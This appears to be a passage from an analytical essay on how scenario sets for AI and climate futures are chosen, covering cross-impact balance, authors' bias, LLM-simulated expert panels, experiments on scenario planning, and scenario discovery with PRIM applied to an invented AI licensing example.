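Lloyd and Schweizer's evidence that formal methods also reduce bias comes mostly from psychology. They cite Grove and Meehl, who reviewed 136 studies and found that predictions from a fixed procedure were almost always at least as accurate as professional judgement on matters such as parole violations. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened, but nobody can yet check a rating of how rivalry between states will affect AI in 2035, so this evidence supports CIB only modestly.

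They also cite ten studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside those ranges 5% to 50% of the time, with a median of 30%. This overconfidence is a good reason to distrust a group that picks four futures by intuition, but the people who fill in the matrix are equally overconfident.

### How preferences get back in

Lloyd and Schweizer accept that authors choose the factors, levels and links under both methods. One of their examples, which has population, income per person and education as its three factors, shows how politics can affect that choice. They acknowledge that population growth depends on women's opportunities in particular. But gender equity is controversial among the national governments that approve the summaries of IPCC reports, so the descriptions refer only to income and education in general. A critic can change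 the ratings in that matrix, but can't use them to produce a scenario in which average schooling rises and women's schooling doesn't, because women's schooling isn't one of the factors.

Cut-offs can matter as much. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built ten scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They scored pairs of levels for consistency on a scale of 0 to 3. In a table of economic, political and social factors, they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3. In a larger table of technologies, they kept only pairs that scored 3, having noted that a smaller set would be easier to analyse. A cut-off made stricter for convenience still affects which futures survive, even though it doesn't reflect a preference for any particular one. Applying both cut-offs to both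 tables would show how much the choice mattered.

The first table began with 16 combinations and ended with three. Filtering removed every world with "rule by none". In the only surviving world of abundance, everyone shares power, while both worlds of scarcity are hierarchies under one ruler or a few. None of the ten scenarios combines autocracy with abundance. This could reflect a considered view of how economies shape politics or a hope that plenty makes people free, and the scores look the same in either case.

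Authors can steer the results less easily through ratings than through cut-offs, though probably more easily than Lloyd and Schweizer suggest. The CIB matrix for the invented example has 60 ratings and three consistent combinations: a race with fast progress, and two calmer worlds with slow or steady progress. The table shows how an author could reach two different endings by changing a few ratings.

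| What the author wants | Change to the matrix | Ratings changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | Weak safety techniques strongly push states to cooperate (−3, +3 instead of 0, 0) | 2 | The race disappears and the two calmer worlds remain |
| Fast progress with strong safety techniques and cooperation | Cooperation no longer affects pace, and fast progress no longer affects relations | 5 | That world joins the set, along with a version that has weak techniques |

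There is a reasonable argument for each change. For example, weak safety techniques might well frighten states into an agreement. But if the author rates that influence at 2 instead of 3, the race scenario ties and passes the filter, so a one-point difference in the rating decides whether a government reads about it.

CIB software recalculates results in seconds, so an author can find these changes by trial and error. An author who couldn't see the results would have trouble finding them. Bias can also enter without dishonesty, because people naturally recheck their ratings when a result looks wrong to them and move on when it looks right. Errors that favour the expected ending are therefore more likely to survive. A dated log of every version would expose this, but a published matrix contains only the final ratings.

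### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best test outside AI concerns the scenarios in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000. Climate researchers needed estimates of future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on how societies develop. The report used the two-axis method. One axis ran from globalisation to regionalism, and the other from conventional economic development to sustainable development.

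Each corner of the grid became a storyline, to which the group fitted trends in population, economic growth, energy, fossil fuels and land use. A2 is a regional world on the conventional path, with slow growth, a large population and continued reliance on cheap fossil fuels. B1 is a globalised, sustainable world with fast growth, a small population and a shift away from fossil fuels. The IPCC provided six illustrative scenarios across the four storylines and called them "equally sound".

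In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested the set with CIB. They split the storylines into factors and levels, scored their internal consistency, and compared them with very many other combinations. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set under-represented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

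Schweizer's earlier account of the work, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, explains why the second finding is the stronger one. Some highly carbon-intensive combinations were perfectly consistent, might have higher emissions than anything the IPCC had discussed, and stayed consistent when she changed the ratings. The IPCC's set did include a fossil-intensive group, so it covered these futures, but only thinly. Supporters of filtering would still hope for a result like this, because the calculation drew attention to a policy-relevant future that a large group of experts had neglected, and the result didn't depend on one or two disputed numbers.

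The low-emission futures were more sensitive to changes in the ratings. The A1T scenarios, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions in the set, became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on clean energy. Someone who trusts climate policy would enter the stronger ratings and find that these futures are fairly consistent, while a sceptic would enter weaker ones and find that they are not. Unlike the test's other result, which holds when opinions change, this one therefore partly reflects the views of whoever enters the ratings.

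CIB's tendency to reject worlds in transition may matter here too, since Schweizer notes that some of the less consistent scenarios described such worlds. A world giving up fossil fuels, which climate policy is meant to bring about, could easily be one of these.

The test can't show why the IPCC's authors neglected the high-carbon futures. Schweizer plausibly attributes this to people imagining futures too much like the present. But nobody recorded which futures the authors expected or wanted before they began, so the gap can't be traced to a preference. Schweizer and Kriegler also knew the storylines when they applied their method, so the test wasn't blind. Schweizer adds that global emissions had recently tracked the highest rates the IPCC considered. This is mildly encouraging for the method, but a few years of growth are little evidence about emissions through 2100.

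Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, but did not test the method a second time. Researchers working on that round surveyed 25 experts to identify 13 factors, drew on 19 expert elicitations, ranked about 1.5 million combinations and used the 1,000 most consistent. Spreading the choices over so many people should dilute any one person's preferences, but not those that most climate experts share, and someone still had to decide to keep 1,000 combinations.

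The later climate work also supports the critics' view that the choice of factors matters. CIB revealed behaviour that researchers could easily miss when their models did not explicitly include social factors such as the quality of governance. Schweizer had made a similar point about the original set, recommending that future scenarios treat energy and emissions policies as separate factors. Researchers can use CIB to work out how a factor affects all the others, but only after someone has decided to include it.

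### When raters disagree

Schweizer's altered ratings show how sensitive the results are, but not how far different experts would disagree. One way to measure that is to give the same factors and levels to two panels and compare the sets they end up with:

overlap = number of scenarios in both sets / number of scenarios in either set

In the invented example, suppose a second panel differs from the first only in thinking that cooperation has no effect on access, one of the changes in the earlier sensitivity test. The panels agree on 58 of 60 ratings, or 97%. Each finds three consistent combinations, but only two of the four distinct combinations are common to both panels, an overlap of 50%. A team that reports only rater agreement could therefore mislead readers about how stable its scenarios are.

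Panels can disagree without being biased. Even the same panel might give different answers a month later if its members are tired or read a definition differently. If two panels' ratings differ no more than one panel's ratings do from one occasion to the next, preferences probably aren't the cause. If preferences were the cause, people who favour a certain future would give higher ratings to the influences that support it. To check for this, a team has to ask its raters which future they favour before they start rating.

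### One model playing every expert

Recruiting a second panel is expensive, so some researchers propose simulating one. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, uses one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The experts cover policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. They are instructed to argue, challenge one another and avoid agreeing too quickly, but they must reach one answer on each item.

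The model supplies almost everything. It chooses 15 factors, gives each three levels, and rates how every level affects every level of the other factors, which takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 ratings. It also rates its confidence in each one from 1 to 5. The factors and levels define about 14 million combinations for each point in time.

A program then makes 10,000 runs from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It draws each rating at random from a range around the model's answer. The standard deviation is 0.2 points for ratings with a confidence of 5 and 1.5 points for those with a confidence of 1. The ranges widen by half by 2050. The program also adds random shocks to the ratings and the resulting scores to see which pathways survive.

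Drawing ratings at random is more thorough than changing a few by hand, but it mainly tests for scattered errors. Each factor receives up to 14 influences. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √14, or about 1.9. If the model instead overrates all 14 influences in favour of clean energy by 0.5, the errors add up to 7. Random draws centred on these biased ratings will mostly reproduce the bias. The width of the draws also depends on the model's own confidence, and overconfidence is one of the problems the method is meant to correct.

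The number of simulated experts offers little protection either. If n experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

where σ² is the variance of one expert's error. Five independent experts cut the variance to 20% of what one expert would produce. With a correlation of 0.8, they cut it only to 84%, which makes the panel worth about 1.2 independent experts. Ross and Ross don't estimate the correlation for their panel, but it is probably high, since all five characters draw on the same training and the same model writes both sides of every argument. They mention that different models could play the different experts. That would help somewhat, although models trained on much of the same text may still share mistakes. Human panels have this problem too, particularly in a field as small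 as AI scenarios.

Ross and Ross openly build a preference into the selection stage. Ten more characters, representing groups such as industry, unions and environmental organisations, choose one pathway from a shortlist. The shortlist must include at least two candidates that reach the best emissions outcome by 2050. Ross and Ross instruct the panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero, and at least one criterion has to reward meeting the target. The panel chose a net-zero pathway. This is a reasonable way to plan for a target, but it means the chosen ending can't be evidence that the procedure resists favoured endings.

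The variety of characters matters less in the ranking than it appears to. The panel agrees on one score s(p, c) for each pathway p on each criterion c, and each character then gives the criteria its own weights. Because every character uses the same scores, averaging their totals gives

value of pathway p = Σ (average weight of c) × s(p, c), summed over every criterion c

The ten characters therefore affect the ranking only through the average of their weights. If industry and environmental groups want opposite things, the ranking is the same as if all ten characters held a middle position. The panel deliberates before its final choice, so a character could still object then.

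The written rules didn't constrain the choice very tightly either. The screening was supposed to drop pathways with late rushes or with setbacks after improvement. But in the chosen pathway, climate policy tightens only in 2045, and public acceptance rises and then falls in the last period. The panel may have applied these tests only to emissions, but their wording is broader.

Ross and Ross check whether scenarios survive changes to the ratings, and they keep transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that others can audit each decision. They report no comparison with human experts or with a second model. A transcript contains the reasons the model gave for a rating, but those reasons may not be what produced it. The transcript also can't show whether people who know the German grid would agree with the rating. Ross and Ross allow human experts to step in at any stage, but none did in their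 demonstration.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave a language model a smaller role in their study of Earth's distant future. Anthropic's Claude described pairs of levels and argued for and against their consistency, and the researchers then reviewed the results and made the final judgements. They say this saved significant time but produced some errors, which they corrected. Human review should catch obvious mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a plausible answer that shifts the reviewer's own opinion. The researchers could have measured how often that happened by scoring a sample of pairs before reading Claude's arguments.

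Haqq-Misra and colleagues also used Claude to draft descriptions of the ten worlds, and they expect that other teams starting from the same combinations might describe them quite differently. They think this variation reflects real uncertainty about the next thousand years, so they don't consider it a weakness. Comparing several teams' versions would also help anyone studying bias, because it would show which details came from the combinations and which from the writers.

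### What a direct test would involve

To find out whether filtering reduces bias, researchers would have to compare scenario sets made with and without it. Before starting, each participant would privately record which futures they expect, which they want, and which scenarios they think their team will publish. An outsider could also predict the published set from the team's earlier writing. If these predictions are just as accurate when the team uses a filter, the filter has had little effect on which scenarios are chosen.

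The organisers would then assign teams at random. Half would filter their combinations and half would choose by discussion. Within each half, some teams would build their own factors and levels while others received a ready-made field, so the organisers could see which step the teams' preferences affect.

| Effect of filtering on the pull towards favoured futures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls with both kinds of field | Filtering reduces the pull |
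| Falls only with the ready-made field | Preferences move into the factors and levels |
| Doesn't fall with either | Preferences survive in the ratings, cut-offs or final choice |

One simple measure of the pull is the share of a set's levels that match the future its author favours. Suppose the author in the invented example favours the race (fast progress, few firms, weak safety techniques and rivalry). The earlier two-axis grid and the set of three CIB scenarios each share 50% of their levels with that future, while the smallest set with level coverage shares 58%. One example proves little, but it shows that a formal method needn't score better than an intuitive one. When teams use different factors, coders who don't know which method each team used would first have to translate the scenarios into a common list of factors.

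Comparing groups also avoids the need for a neutral baseline. The researchers only have to check whether teams that favour fast progress include it less often when they filter.

The raters should work blind as far as possible. They would receive pairs in random order, wouldn't see which combinations their answers keep or remove, and wouldn't be the people who chose the factors. The teams would set their cut-offs and selection rules before anyone did the calculations. Blinding can only be partial, because an AI expert who reads "fast progress" and "weak safety techniques" can guess which story the pair belongs to.

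A low bias score isn't enough to justify filtering, because five combinations drawn at random would also score low, even though some of them might make no sense. The test therefore also needs a group of randomly drawn sets, and outside judges who rate the plausibility of every set without knowing how it was chosen. The results would support filtering if its sets were less predictable from the authors' preferences than sets chosen by discussion, and more plausible than the random sets.

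Such a test would need many teams. A standard rule of thumb is that comparing two groups takes about 16/d² teams per group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 16 teams per group, and detecting an effect half that size takes about 64. Few AI organisations could pay for that many teams of experts. Students would cost less, but their preferences are probably weaker than those of people who have spent years arguing about AI.

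Smaller tests are feasible. Sealed predictions would take each team member perhaps an hour. With a simulated panel, researchers could tell the characters to hope for one ending, then for the opposite, then give no such instruction, and measure how much the ratings change. Ross and Ross say that parallel runs take little extra effort. The results would apply to the model simulating the panel and not to human experts, but they would show how easily a preference in the instructions affects the ratings.

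GO-Science, CFG, and Kilian and colleagues don't mention sealed predictions, a second team or a comparison set in the published accounts of their AI exercises. CFG's consultation with outside experts came closest to an independent check, but those experts commented on narratives CFG had already selected. A second panel could repeat GO-Science's 2023 filter in about an afternoon, though only GO-Science could compare the results with its unpublished shortlist.

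## Whether balanced sets improve decisions

Even a set of scenarios entirely free of its authors' preferences might not help its readers. To show that balanced sets improve decisions, researchers would have to find that scenarios change what people decide, that the changes are improvements, and that they depend on how the scenarios were chosen. Experiments provide some evidence that scenarios change decisions, but much less evidence that the changes are improvements. Researchers have hardly tested the effect of how scenarios are chosen.

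### Experiments with students

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts, and scenarios might correct this. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and to give a range around each forecast. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that a detailed story makes an unlikely future feel more likely (the conjunction fallacy), which offsets people's excessive confidence in the future they expected.

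Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that this experiment had no control group. The students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them the same question twice. And a wider range is an improvement only if the first one was too narrow.

In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues think the disagreement may come from the use of a control group or from the MBA students knowing more about their subject. Their review reports only the direction of the two effects, so it doesn't show whether either was large enough to matter.

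Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied decisions rather than confidence. Their 252 graduate management students showed less framing bias after scenario planning, meaning their choices depended less on whether the same options were described as gains or losses. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an interesting exercise may well think they decided better.

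### Freight planners in three workshops

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts working on a real decision. American transport agencies invited company executives, government planners and others to workshops to assess investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The researchers wrote four scenarios using the two-axis method, and each workshop used three or four of them. Participants gave their recommendations before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and finally after hearing how the investments fared in all of them.

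| Measure | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department: recommendations held with high certainty | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port: average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency: choices of the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency: choices of the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Federal agency: choices of the most flexible strategy | 7% | 11% |

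Average confidence hardly changed, although participants revised their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of the judgements at the state department and 70% at the port. Preferences for flexibility changed more. At the federal agency, the share of participants who chose to commit to specific projects fell by 15 percentage points, and more wanted to keep their options open.

It isn't clear that this was an improvement. Flexibility has drawbacks, and Phadnis and colleagues mention that much of the infrastructure was in poor condition, so building immediately may have been right in any future. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, and the questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible. The statistical tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. The 351 pairs of answers at the federal agency came from only 27 people, who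 each judged 13 types of infrastructure, and answers from the same person are not independent.

The most relevant result for selection came from the middle stage, after each participant had worked through a single scenario. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation. At the port, 47% of all changed judgements became more favourable to the investment and 53% became less favourable. The favourable share was 63% when a group had voted the investment useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 69% when a group had voted it wasteful.

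Participants therefore tended to move towards whatever their own scenario favoured. If that holds more widely, an agency that leaves a future out of its set will probably undervalue the investments that suit that future. The evidence is a little circular, because the people whose opinions the study measured also cast the votes that classified the investments. Scenarios also had less influence on judgements that participants were already certain about. At the port, 37% of those judgements changed, compared with 71% overall.

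Surveys of companies don't settle the question either. A 2001 field study found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues note that successful firms may be more likely to adopt it.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) made a more direct comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. All participants explored many strategies using a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts.

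The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but participants with scenarios more often picked robust strategies, meaning ones that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. The difference was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not necessarily large. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to participants with scenarios paying more attention to the worst futures.

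Whether they chose better depends on what the fishery's managers want. A robust strategy usually performs somewhat worse in the most likely future but gives more protection in others. That is sensible when nobody trusts the forecast, or when a collapse of the fish stock would be irreversible. If the forecast is good and the fishery can withstand a bad year, participants who followed the forecast may have chosen better.

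### Changing the way scenarios are selected

None of these experiments compared balanced sets with sets chosen another way. Phadnis and colleagues used a single set, and Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts. The experiments can support using scenarios in general, but not choosing a balanced set.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) came closer in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. They ran two experiments on scenarios derived by computer from model results, and interviewed experts about these and about scenarios from qualitative methods. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and more useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing. The study measured what users thought of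 each kind, which may differ from how well they would decide with it.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, varied the selection of scenarios, though in a simulation with no human users. In the simulation, a hypothetical town has to decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Pollution saves money, but too much of it pushes the lake past a threshold. The researchers tested 4,611 strategies on 300 sets of scenarios. Some sets spread evenly over the possible futures, some clustered around four different futures, and some ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best.

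McPhail and colleagues found that the choice of scenario set often changed a strategy's robustness score by more than 10% but usually had little effect on how the strategies ranked. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.8 means that two scenario sets put 90% of the pairs of strategies in the same order.

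This suggests that a less carefully balanced set would often lead to the same choice, which slightly weakens the case for putting great effort into balance. But the smallest sets had 20 scenarios, while published AI sets have five to ten. Rankings can also be very similar overall but differ on which strategy comes first, which is what a government most needs to know. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to hold only for this case.

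They also describe an earlier study of airport planning in which the choice of scenarios reversed the decision. A fixed plan outperformed an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide range. The two cases suggest that leaving out part of the range does more harm than covering it unevenly. That would favour level coverage over exact factor balance, although two simulated cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

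### When equal space misleads

Balance could even make decisions worse. Suppose a factor has two levels, with chances of 90% and 10%. A balanced set of four scenarios shows each level twice, so a reader who treats the scenarios as equally likely will give the less likely level a 50% chance, five times the true figure.

This can change what a government buys. For example, a safeguard might cost £2 million and prevent a loss of £10 million if the remote level occurs.

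| Chance of the remote level | Expected loss without the safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Cheaper choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | £1 million | £2 million | No safeguard |
| 50% (from counting scenarios) | £5 million | £2 million | Safeguard |

A planner can make this mistake without stating any probabilities. Scoring a policy in each scenario and averaging the scores gives every scenario the same weight. McPhail and colleagues list this average among their measures of robustness, under the name Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.

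Defenders reply that exploratory scenarios are not meant to indicate probability. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) distinguishes scenario analysis from forecasting by arguing that scenarios rest on plausible assumptions rather than extrapolation from the past. On this view, readers misuse scenarios when they count them to estimate a probability.

The reply works when the scenarios serve as a stress test, which is how CFG recommends using its own set. If a policy fails in one scenario, the government learns something whether that scenario makes up a tenth of the set or half. A planner who looks only at each policy's worst result will reach the same decision whatever the remote level's share, as long as the set includes it. But the reply doesn't help a finance ministry with money for only one of two safeguards. The ministry needs some idea of how likely the scenarios are, and if the set comes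 without probabilities, it may infer them by counting scenarios.

Making the set proportional isn't practical. Showing a 10% level at its true frequency would take ten scenarios, and showing a 1% level would take 100, so small sets would have to leave both out.

### Adding probabilities afterwards

A reasonable compromise is to select the scenarios for coverage and assign probabilities later. In the example above, the two scenarios with the remote level would get 5% each and the other two 45% each. The remote level stays in the set because the scenarios were selected without considering probability.

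With several factors, the weights have to satisfy

Σ w(s) = 1 and Σ w(s) × z(s, a) = p(a) for every level a

where w(s) is the weight of scenario s and can't be negative, z(s, a) again records whether the scenario contains level a (1 or 0), and p(a) is the probability that the team gives to that level. A small set often has no such weights. In the earlier set of three scenarios with level coverage, slow progress and wide access appear only in the same scenario. Any weights would make them equally likely, so a team that gives slow progress a 40% chance and wide access 10% cannot express its view.

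Pairwise coverage reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the earlier set of six, rivalry between states occurs only with wide access or fast progress. If wide access has a 10% chance and fast progress a 20% chance, no weighting of the six scenarios can give rivalry more than a 30% chance, though many people would think it much more likely.

The team can avoid this by estimating probabilities over the whole field and assigning every combination to the scenario it most resembles. A scenario's weight is then the probability that the future will resemble it more than any other scenario in the set. The estimates will still be rough, so ranges would show the uncertainty better than single numbers. The team should also expect to revise them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tying such revisions to observable events. For example, if AI systems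 could complete several-week software projects without help, planners would revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

A government often doesn't need an exact probability. The £2 million safeguard is worth buying on average if the remote level has more than a 20% chance, since 2/10 = 0.2. So officials who put the chance at 5% and 12% can agree not to buy it, if they care only about average cost.

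### Starting from the futures in which a plan fails

Another approach is to choose scenarios by how they affect a particular plan. Groves and Lempert (2007) and Bryant and Lempert (2010), among others, developed this method, called scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines a vulnerable case as a combination of uncertain inputs for which a policy fails to meet its requirements. Analysts look for a simple description that fits many vulnerable cases, such as "low rainfall and high demand". They call this description a box because it sets limits on a few of the inputs. Each box becomes a scenario, which covers a range of possible futures instead of a single combination of inputs.

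Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*. The analysts simulate the plan under thousands of different assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then searches for boxes that do well on three measures. Coverage, which is unrelated to the level coverage in earlier sections, is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. Interpretability means the box limits only a few inputs, so people can understand it.

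A common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density. The user picks one of the resulting boxes that balances coverage against density, removes its runs from the data, and repeats the process to look for a second kind of failure.

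The invented example is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the government plans to license the few companies that build the strongest models and to inspect every new model before its release. It expects this plan to fail under three conditions:

- access is wide and safety techniques are weak, because unlicensed developers release dangerous models
- progress is fast and safety techniques are weak, because inspectors can't keep up
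- progress is fast and states are rivals, because the government waives inspections to stay ahead

The plan fails in five of the 16 combinations that the exclusion rules left. The algorithm removes one level at a time here, because a level is the smallest slice it can cut, and breaks ties by keeping the larger box. It first removes strong safety techniques, which raises the density of failures from 31% to 50%. Next it removes few firms, and the remaining box of wide access and weak techniques contains only failures. It then sets those combinations aside and removes slow and then steady progress, which leaves a box of fast progress.

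| Box | Combinations | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16 | 5 | 100% | 31% |
| Weak safety techniques | 8 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Wide access and weak safety techniques | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Fast progress | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| The last two boxes together | 6 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

The government now has two scenarios that together contain every failure. It could reach a density of 100% by further narrowing the fast-progress box to fast progress with weak techniques, but this would exclude the failure in which techniques are strong and states are rivals.

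None of the three sets selected earlier for coverage or balance contains that failure. Each set includes two scenarios in which the licensing plan fails, both with weak safety techniques. A government that used any of these sets could easily conclude that better safety techniques would make its plan work, although the plan also fails with strong techniques if states race. Balancing the factors in a set doesn't ensure that the set shows why a particular plan fails.

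The same sets also illustrate the lake result. Compare the licensing plan with an international treaty that fails whenever states are rivals:

| Scenarios used for the test | Licensing fails | Treaty fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations | 31% | 63% |
| Three with level coverage | 67% | 67% |
| Six with factor balance | 33% | 50% |
| Six with pairwise coverage | 33% | 50% |

The failure rates vary a great deal. But licensing comes out ahead in every test except the smallest, where the two plans tie.

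### River water and terrorism insurance

Lempert and colleagues describe two real uses. In one, the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with the seven states that share the Colorado River to test its management plan on 24,000 futures, using 26 measures of performance. Whether the plan failed depended most on the river's average flow over fifty years and on its driest eight-year period. Officials could then look for near-term actions and contingency measures to address those conditions, and for trends to monitor.

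The other case was a 2007 study by RAND, an American research organisation, done while Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. From more than a dozen uncertain parameters, scenario discovery picked out the probability of a large attack and the compensation the government would pay to people without insurance. A senator who supported renewal cited the study in debate, and opponents called the study "insidious". This shows that the study reached the people making the decision, which is rarely shown for scenario exercises, but it doesn't show that Congress decided better.

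Scenario discovery also leaves room for preferences. A ministry that wants its plan to pass can set a low standard when it defines failure. People also choose between boxes. In an example from Lempert (2020) with about 800 runs of an energy model, policymakers and analysts choose the clusters that best suit their decision. Density is also easy to misread. A density of 75% for fast progress means that the plan fails in three of the four combinations in the box. This may differ from the chance of failure given fast progress, because the four combinations may not be equally likely.

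### Failures that differ from one another

Picking the most typical failures could produce several versions of the same disaster. For this reason, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues proposed in 2016 to combine vulnerability with diversity. In the invented example, a team could first keep the five failures and then choose the three that differ most from one another. Counting the factors on which each pair differs, the best total is 8, and this set reaches it:

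- slow progress, wide access, weak safety techniques, rivalry
- fast progress, few firms, weak safety techniques, cooperation
- fast progress, few firms, strong safety techniques, rivalry

Each scenario shows a different way for the licensing plan to fail. In the first, there are too many developers to license. In the second, inspectors can't keep up with the models even though states cooperate. In the third, a race overrides inspections. The set omits the scenario most people would probably write first, which combines fast progress, weak techniques and rivalry. That scenario would add little, because its two reasons for failure already appear separately.

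A set made entirely of failures is also biased. It doesn't show the government what success would look like, and readers may conclude that the plan is hopeless even though it works in 11 of the 16 combinations. Adding one or two successes would help. The team could also relax the filter by scoring each set on how much its scenarios matter to the decision and on how diverse they are, then looking at the sets for which neither score can rise without lowering the other.

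A government that selects scenarios by vulnerability also needs different ones when its plan changes, for example if it drops licensing in favour of the treaty. A balanced set can serve several departments with different plans. Selection by vulnerability is therefore better for a ministry testing a draft law, while coverage better suits a body such as GO-Science that publishes for the whole government.

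### AI policy without a simulator

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments preparing for AI emergencies use Robust Decision Making, the wider method to which scenario discovery belongs. Governments would start from a broad and representative set of scenarios and list the capabilities each one requires. Since the list would far exceed any budget, they would favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. The first criterion makes the composition of the set important again. In the earlier set with pairwise coverage, four scenarios have few firms and two have wide access, so a capability that helps only with few firms would look twice as valuable as one that helps only with wide access, purely because of the exclusion rules.

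This is a recommendation, and no one seems to have completed an application of scenario discovery to AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures and use PRIM to find where a think tank's policies fail. Its author didn't know of anyone doing this for AI governance.

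The proposal explains the idea with the board game Othello, where a player could test a strategy on billions of simulated games and learn that it fails near the end. The main difficulty is that nobody has a trusted model of how companies, states and AI systems will affect one another, whereas Othello has known rules and the Colorado study had an established model of the river. An analyst would have to write the rules, so the failures the algorithm found would partly result from the analyst's own assumptions. According to the proposal, if several think tanks adapted the same base model, they could all miss the same failures.

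A team without a simulator can still work through a table of combinations by hand, as in the licensing example, and ask experts where the plan would fail. Five hundred combinations would take a few days. The experts would be guessing, but they would have to write down why each failure happens. Others could then dispute their reasons.

Researchers could also run the missing experiment on selection by adapting existing AI exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises exposed gaps in capability, but every group faced the same basic scenario, so the results can't show which gaps a different scenario would have revealed. Organisers of a similar series could randomly give half the groups a balanced set and the other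 half a set picked by experts, then compare how well the groups' plans hold up in futures that neither set contained. With five groups on each side, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.8 standard deviations by the rule of thumb from the previous section.
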